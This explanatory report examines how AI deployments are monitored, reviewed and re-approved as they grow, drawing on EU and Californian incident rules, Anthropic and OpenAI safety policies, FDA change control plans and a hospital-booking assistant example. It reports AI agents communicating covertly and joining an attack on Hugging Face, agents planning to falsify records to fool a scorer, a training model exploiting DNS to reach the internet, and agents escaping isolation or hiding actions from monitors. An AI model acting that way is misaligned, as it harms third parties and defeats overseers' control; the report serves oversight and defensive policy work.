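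Keeping monitoring effective takes testing as well as spending. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that worked well on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

### Safeguards that stopped at the product

The July attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when monitoring covers only part of a company's work. The AI agents involved were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and weren't supposed to access the internet or communicate with one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel, and that around 700 joined the attack.

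OpenAI's products had safeguards that could have helped, but the company hadn't extended them to all of its internal tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. In a later experiment, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers.

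OpenAI had a sound reason to remove the filter that blocks attempted cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do in an attack and the filter would have spoiled the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only observes and alerts. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that monitoring wasn't running on the main model involved because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

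OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but hard to check, and OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, having improved its monitors using what its investigation found. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt didn't examine that investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies, so their report confirms the agents' behaviour but not this claim.

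The health authority could make a similar mistake by monitoring the live assistant but not the copy the supplier uses to test new versions. If that copy can access the real calendar, patients need the same protection from it.

### Getting an alert to someone who can act

Better detection wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because people at OpenAI had already noticed parts of it. An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but OpenAI reports that the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who handled a further incident in early July didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

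NIST's workshop participants described the same uncertainty about what to do once a monitor finds something unusual. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that much AI governance ends in reports and dashboards that don't control whether a system stays in use. He proposes tying measurements to defined states, such as restricted use or reassessment. He demonstrates the approach on fairness measures, mainly in facial recognition, which provides little evidence about whether it would work for agents.

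In June, the staff on call had to find a reason to stop the run. OpenAI has since made pausing the default when an alert is serious enough. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

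Such a rule works only if serious alerts are rare. If each of the assistant's 1,000 daily false alerts paused the whole service, the service would never run. The authority could hold just the session that caused the alert, and pause the assistant only for a short list of events, such as a burst of cancellations that no patient requested. The authority would also have to name a person who can withdraw the assistant's write access at any hour, because an alert sent only to the supplier may reach someone who has no control over the authority's calendar.

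### Incidents that developers must report

Most of this evidence stays inside the companies that collect it unless a law requires them to share it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

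| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

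California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
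- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The public can also report incidents to the same office. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives the state some information about work that never reaches customers.

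Neither regime clearly required a report on the Hugging Face attack. The EU's duties concern models that a developer places on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In California, the closest category of reportable incident is deception of the developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that planned to falsify their records were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents to the attack, which was sooner than either deadline required. But both deadlines run only from when the developer becomes aware of an incident. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June might not have triggered either deadline, so a company that handles early warnings badly can report late and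 still comply.

Both sets of rules also focus on severe events, but growth often increases the number of minor ones. If the assistant wrongly cancelled 10,000 appointments in a week and nobody suffered serious harm, SB 53 would not require a report, and the EU code might not either. The health authority would have to require such reports in its own terms with the supplier.

A developer's own report of an incident is not an independent investigation, and SB 53 requires only a short, plain description of what happened. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. A commenter on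 the LessWrong copy called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of US air crash investigators, required by law if companies refuse. METR's proposal is less demanding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

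## When a review is triggered and what happens during it

Monitoring can show that a deployment's terms no longer fit, but it doesn't oblige anyone to rewrite them. A review trigger is a date, a measured change or an event after which somebody must re-examine the terms. The health authority's pilot had one trigger, the evaluation on day 100. Over the next two years, the assistant's sessions grew ten-thousandfold and somebody gave it write access to the calendar, but neither change obliged anyone to review the terms.

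### How much can change between two dates

A date is the easiest trigger to write and to check. Whether it comes often enough depends on how fast the system grows. If a quantity doubles every d months, then between two reviews T months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Suppose the terms remain acceptable until the quantity has grown by a factor of k. Setting 2^(T/d) equal to k and solving for T gives the longest acceptable interval:

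T = d × log2(k)

Here log2(k) is the number of doublings in k-fold growth. With a doubling time of 4 months, there are three doublings, or eightfold growth, between yearly reviews. If the terms are adequate for only a twofold rise, somebody has to review them every 4 months.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth between yearly reviews | Longest interval that keeps growth to fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
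| ChatGPT's weekly users, November 2023 to autumn 2026 | about 10 months | 2.3-fold | 20 months |
| A quantity that doubles every 4 months | 4 months | 8-fold | 8 months |
| The appointment assistant's daily sessions | 1.8 months | about 100-fold | 3.6 months |

New terms also take time to write and agree. If L months pass between a review and the day its new terms take effect, the old terms stay in force for T + L months after the evidence behind them. The interval then has to be shorter:

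T = d × log2(k) − L

With a doubling time of 4 months and a tolerated growth factor of two, a one-month delay in amending the terms leaves three months between reviews. If the delay is four months, no interval is short enough, and the authority would have to amend its terms faster or limit growth while it works on them.

The formula assumes steady growth, but a second hospital might join the service and double its sessions overnight. Growth can also speed up, as METR found at Anthropic. If a quantity that doubled every 4 months began to grow 1.9 times as fast, it would increase roughly 50-fold between yearly reviews instead of eightfold.

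The measure that triggers a review also has to keep working. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger requires only a comparison with an existing model, so it can still work when nobody can say exactly how far a model is from the threshold.

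### Reviews that follow measured growth

A trigger based on a measured change prompts reviews more often when growth is faster. Anthropic used one until February 2026. According to the changelog in its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains). It also called for one after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the work on a model after its main training run.

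The current policy gives an example in which training compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would grow fourfold in about 7.6 months, and the next assessment would then be due. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the assessment would be due after 3.8 months. A fixed six-month interval would allow threefold growth between assessments in the first case and ninefold in the second.

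The policy's first version, from 2023, also called for tests that gave warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale away from a dangerous ability. This buffer suits tests at every fourfold rise in scale, because a model just outside it at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0 because it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques.

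The first version of Anthropic's policy set a three-month interval between assessments, and Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late. It said the extra days had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. With a doubling time of four months, this raises the growth between assessments from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. The longer interval is still defensible, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do. In the first-year review where it reported the delay, Anthropic also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

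Version 3.0 replaced the fixed multiple with a calendar in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models and of its safeguards, every three to six months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps that interval and requires a separate analysis of a single model in two cases:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
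- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

"Significantly" has no number attached, so outsiders can't easily tell when an analysis is due. But this flexibility lets Anthropic's staff take into account capability gains from extra inference compute, which a fourfold rule would miss.

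Both of these triggers concern a model's capability or the risks it poses. A tenfold increase in users alone would not be covered until the next regular report. That could take about seven months, because reports can be six months apart and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide trigger based on measured capability. Companies would agree on capability limits and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass one. The industry could adjust the limits as trust in safety techniques grew. The main measure would be perplexity (how well a model predicts the continuation of a text), combined with other evaluations.

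Perplexity, like training compute, doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this limitation of perplexity and also accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Events, and combining triggers

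Some changes happen in a single step, so the trigger for reviewing them has to specify the event. The assistant's write access, for example, took effect as soon as somebody granted it, and no growth curve would have predicted it.

Xavier's paper on the public sector proposes a review every three or six months, with extra reviews after incidents, model updates and changes in autonomy. The EU's rules for the most capable models, which its code of practice sets out in detail, also combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. OpenAI applies these rules through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

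| Arrangement | Dates | Measured changes | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Fourfold rise in effective compute | |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months | | Release of a significantly more capable model; discovery of significantly greater risk from an internal one |
| OpenAI, according to Blockport | Model reports at least every six months; the framework itself at least once a year | | Post-training that changes a model's capabilities; new integrations that raise the risk |
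| Xavier's proposal | Every three or six months | | Incidents, model updates, changes in autonomy |

OpenAI's six-month duty is limited because the company can reconsider a report and leave it unchanged. The duty to revise a report after a risky integration is more useful for agents, because an assistant that gains access to a calendar has a new integration even if the model stays the same.

Each kind of trigger covers a gap in the others. A date catches slow drift that nobody reported, a measured change catches growth that outpaces the calendar, and an event catches a new permission the day somebody grants it. The authority could therefore review the arrangement at whichever of these comes first:

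- six months after the last review
- the day that daily sessions reach ten times their number at the last review
- the day that somebody gives the assistant a new tool or permission, the supplier changes the model, or the assistant seriously harms a patient

If the assistant's growth had been steady, the first two would have fallen at almost the same time and led to four reviews in two years. If a large hospital had joined in the second month, the session count would have triggered the next review sooner.

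A long list of triggering events can also produce more reviews than anyone has time for, since suppliers update their models often. The authority could start with a short check and hold a full review only if an assumption behind the terms has changed. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2024 in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Previously, a model that reached a certain level of ability to operate and copy itself autonomously would automatically require stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made that level a checkpoint, so reaching it would prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards.

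### What a review examines

A company can test a model on schedule for years without asking whether the thresholds and safeguards in its policy are still right. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore lists evaluation timing and policy updates as separate elements.

In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds each time it moved to stricter safeguards. In each of its current Risk Reports, the company must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report, and how this affected the level of risk. It must also examine its decisions since that report to use certain high-risk models internally, and judge whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of new information.

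Anthropic's policy sets out the procedure:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.
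4. They share the report, their decisions and the internal comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks. That argument needs closer scrutiny because every developer could make it at once.

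A full outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request an outside review. In either case, Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but its executives can decide without waiting for the comments.

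### What the system may do in the meantime

The system usually keeps running during a review. If the assistant makes ten serious errors a day, it will make 300 during a 30-day review before anyone changes the terms. The arrangement therefore needs a rule for the review period.

| Interim rule | What it means for the assistant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It keeps its permissions and can go on growing | Any fault continues and affects more people |
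| Cap | It keeps working at the present volume | Any fault continues at its present rate |
| Restrict | The calendar software refuses cancellations that a clerk hasn't approved | The authority needs about 33 clerks, if 0.8% of sessions include a cancellation |
| Pause | It stops | A million sessions a day fall back on staff who can't handle them |
| Roll back | The supplier restores the previous model | It doesn't help if volume or a new permission caused the problem |

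How the system should operate during a review depends on what triggered the review. A scheduled date is no evidence that anything has gone wrong, so the system can normally continue. When sessions reach ten times their number at the last review, the existing evidence no longer covers that volume, and a cap keeps usage from growing further beyond it. A wrongful cancellation is evidence of a fault, which justifies restricting or pausing at least the function that caused it.

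The interim rule also affects how long the review takes. If the system keeps running unchanged, the supplier gains from delay, and if it has stopped, the reviewer comes under pressure to approve it. EU law contains both arrangements, since the AI Act applies the stricter duties during a dispute and the Digital Services Act applies them only after a decision.

The authority could easily pause the pilot because clerks could write 100 replies a day themselves. Two years later, it could realistically pause only one function or one clinic at a time, so it would need software that can do this, and it should test that software before it has to pause anything.

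### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI used several of these interim rules in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and as it prepared a more capable model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development.

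OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation before tightening its controls, work on Astra would have continued under the old ones for another 25 days. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had treated the lack of evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy as a reason not to apply a safeguard.

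OpenAI described its other changes on 18 August. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and network controls meant to prevent one compromised component from giving access to the internet. These requirements are strictest for work involving Astra. OpenAI also wants more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas it previously concentrated on particular stages.

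These requirements become stricter as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI did not tie them to a specific amount of training compute, so a larger training run calls for stronger safeguards only if it produces, or might produce, a more capable model. This avoids the drift that affects compute thresholds, but it makes the safeguards depend on timely capability tests. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, so that protection improves along with capability. If the defending models shared a weakness with the models they guard, it could then go unnoticed.

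The August and September measures covered different work:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What allowed work to resume or continue |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then assessed each workload separately |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the stricter security requirements | Each workload moved to a secure environment, with safety and alignment research first |
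| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI hardened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring |
| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs continued, to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI tested its defences and repaired the weaknesses it found |

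Most of these restricted particular work, and only the last came close to a general stop. They all applied to OpenAI's own research and internal use. Even so, OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

The September pause began after a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was much faster than the company's response in the spring. The incident also showed that the August work had not closed every route to the internet. OpenAI had only begun to introduce its new network controls in August, so the affected run may not have had all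 of them.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also quotes OpenAI as saying it saw no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training.

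Outsiders can't fully check whether OpenAI resumed training too soon. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in 2026. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

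OpenAI later described a system called the Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so a pause doesn't depend on each research team adding its own off switch.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026, but said it made this decision independently of any security incident. In February it had withdrawn its general commitment to pause, so its policy would not have required the delay in most circumstances.

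OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect these changes. As of late November 2026 there was no sign of the revised version, and the latest published version was from April 2025. Much of what OpenAI requires in practice therefore appears only in blog posts. This lets the company respond quickly but makes it harder for outsiders to hold it to a requirement.

### Safety cases that reopen

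OpenAI has since begun to organise these decisions around safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The reference to context matters most for a growing system, because the context can change while the system stays the same.

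A safety case can tell the authority which changes matter, provided that it lists its assumptions and somebody watches each one. The case for the assistant might include these:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Interim rule |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk has approved every cancellation | One unapproved cancellation in the calendar's own log | Withdraw write access |
| Daily sessions stay below ten times the number at the last review | The daily count | Cap the volume |
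| Every reply comes from the model version that the authority tested | A different version number on a reply | Roll back to the tested version |
| Staff read 1,000 random sessions a day | Fewer than 1,000 on two days running | Cap the volume until they catch up |

When one assumption fails, the authority only has to reopen the parts of the argument that depend on it. If the supplier changes the model, the test results need replacing, but the evidence that the calendar software blocks unapproved cancellations remains valid. This shortens the review and so reduces L, the delay in the interval formula. The method can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down. The original pilot relied on the unwritten assumption that the assistant couldn't change the calendar, and no one was checking whether that remained true.

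OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unforeseen ways at each new level of capability. This unforeseen complexity is also a reason to reopen the safety case often.

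By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the argument changes at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and allows no live internet access. Once staff or customers use the model, it has wider access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

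Reviews at each stage suit a model whose access widens in a few large steps. They are less useful once the model reaches the public, since no later stage remains to trigger a review. If a health authority's assistant grew from 100 sessions a day to a million, it would be in the last stage throughout, so the authority would still need triggers based on dates and volume.

A safety case also needs a reader who can challenge it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers thought this fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations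 seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Access to employees matters because documents record only the assumptions their writers thought of. In the spring, staff noticed agents communicating without permission. An assessor who could talk freely to those staff might have learned that an assumption had failed before the failure appeared in any safety report.

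## Changes approved in advance and changes that need new approval

Reviewers approve a system as it was when they examined it. The supplier may replace the model three weeks later, and the authority's staff may connect the system to another database the week after. If each approval takes five months and the supplier updates the system every month, the approved version is about five updates behind the latest one. The supplier could stop updating, which would leave known faults in place, or release updates without approval. Some regulators offer a third option, approving certain changes in advance.

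### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for AI medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which is a list of future changes, with tests for each, that the FDA approves along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

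- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also says how often updates will come, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Each planned change has its own test, with a pass mark set in advance.
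- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests reduce the risks. The FDA's Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, adds that it should cover the changes together as well as one by one.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. It trained the software on images from one brand of scanner and wants to add a second brand later. The FDA lists new sources of the same kind of input among the changes that may suit a plan.

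The manufacturer describes the change and promises that the software will still catch at least 90% of pneumonia cases. Its protocol requires testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The impact assessment identifies a risk that retraining for the new scanner will make the software worse on the old one, so the protocol requires tests on both scanners. The FDA authorises the device and the plan together.

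A year later the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on n X-rays that show pneumonia. If the software catches a share p of them, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The protocol requires this figure, not just p, to be at least 90%. With 372 cases caught out of 400, p is 93% and the lower end is 90.5%, so the update passes. If it also passes the test on the old scanner, the manufacturer records the results, updates the labelling and releases it without asking the FDA again. With 366 cases caught, p would be 91.5% but the lower end would be only 88.8%, and the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan, which generally requires a new submission.

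### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't change what the device is for. If the manufacturer wanted the X-ray software to look for lung cancer, it would need a new authorisation however well the software performed. The FDA also expects manufacturers to leave most changes to the indications for use, such as the conditions and patients a device is meant for, out of their plans, because it would struggle to judge the safety of those changes in advance. It may accept retraining that improves results for a particular group of the patients the device was originally authorised for.

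Vague plans are also unacceptable. In 2024 draft guidance for medical devices generally, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

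The FDA doesn't check each update before release, and when the manufacturer next applies for an authorisation, the agency doesn't intend to reassess changes that followed the plan. This saves a lot of time, but it makes patients depend on the manufacturer's own testing.

Manufacturers often get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new submission. This rule prevents a series of small updates that the FDA never examined from becoming the standard for the next product.

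### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that somebody assessed in advance, but it starts from a definition of the changes that need a new assessment. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a later change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

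- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A system that has been substantially modified is legally new and needs another assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Under the recital, a system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and had assessed at the start. As with the FDA's plans, a provider can therefore avoid repeated approvals by planning changes in advance.

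It is unclear whether many ordinary updates meet the definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the system to assess current employees for promotion, feeds it new kinds of data and has it analyse videos, the combination is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on which changes count as substantial.

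CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and both would benefit from this reading. But a new assessment may cost less than companies fear. CERRE points to EU guidance on product rules under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change didn't affect.

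These rules will apply later than the EU first planned. The Omnibus, the set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education
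- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I

The Act's general starting date had been 2 August 2026, so systems in the first group get 16 more months.

### How a user can become the provider

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and gives it lighter duties than the system's provider. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk (as summarised by datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

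The last of these can happen without any technical work. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it left the chatbot unchanged. If the company instead gives the chatbot to all its staff, and some people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates without any company decision to use it for hiring, it is unclear whether the company has become a provider.

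Agents make this harder, because an agent might perform a high-risk task as one step toward a broader goal. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft treats linked actions by agents as high-risk if they serve a high-risk purpose. CERRE argues that the Commission still needs to settle who is responsible when no person chose that purpose.

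A deployer that becomes the provider needs information that only the original provider has. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate, for example by sharing documents and giving technical access, unless that provider had clearly forbidden turning its system into a high-risk one. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the deployer to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider might therefore keep testing its product as a drafting aid while the deployer uses it to make decisions.

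### The one-third test for modified models

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model. The European Commission presumes that it does if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The example model from earlier took 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would be 3.2 × 10^24. A typical fine-tune, at 1% of the original compute, would use 9.6 × 10^22. Even a fine-tune at 14%, near the top of the known range, would use less than half the limit. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it wants modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

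The result can change if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the limit is then a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. If the example model doesn't count as having systemic risk, the fallback limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, and the typical fine-tune would use almost three times that. A company could therefore become a provider by doing work that would bring it no new duties if it knew the original model's training compute.

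A modifier above the limit has to document only its own changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, but it takes on the full duties if the model has systemic risk. The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the result remains the same model however much compute the original developer adds. The original developer already has a provider's duties, so the benefit of this exemption is limited.

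The test is easy to apply, but it measures the effort behind a change, and a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied a more direct method, which compares the model's abilities or its individual answers before and after the change. That would catch more of the changes that matter, but somebody would have to run the tests and decide how large a difference makes a model new. Neither method would detect a new permission given to an agent, because the model itself stays the same.

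### Five changes to the appointment assistant

As long as the assistant only handles appointments, it is probably neither a medical device in the United States nor a high-risk system in the EU. It might be both if it also judged which patients needed to be seen first. Suppose it does this and both sets of rules apply in full.

| Change | Under the FDA's rules | Under the EU's definition |
|---|---|---|
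| Growth from 100 sessions a day to a million | The device hasn't changed, so there is nothing to approve | The system hasn't changed, unless its stated conditions of use include a volume limit |
| A newer model behind the same interface | Within the plan only if the plan specifies the change and the new model passes the tests | Substantial if nobody foresaw it and it affects compliance, for example through lower accuracy |
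| A new language | Possibly within the plan, if the authorised patients include its speakers | Substantial if nobody foresaw it and errors in that language affect compliance |
| Permission to cancel bookings | Outside any plan if it changes the intended use, as it probably does | Probably substantial, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Longer unattended runs | Depends on whether anyone changed the software | Possibly substantial if someone changed the oversight arrangements; unclear if clerks simply intervene less |

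The permission to cancel most clearly needs new approval, because the assistant moves from advising a clerk to taking actions that directly affect patients. In the EU, granting that permission could make the authority itself the provider. CERRE lists new tools and changes to human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance.

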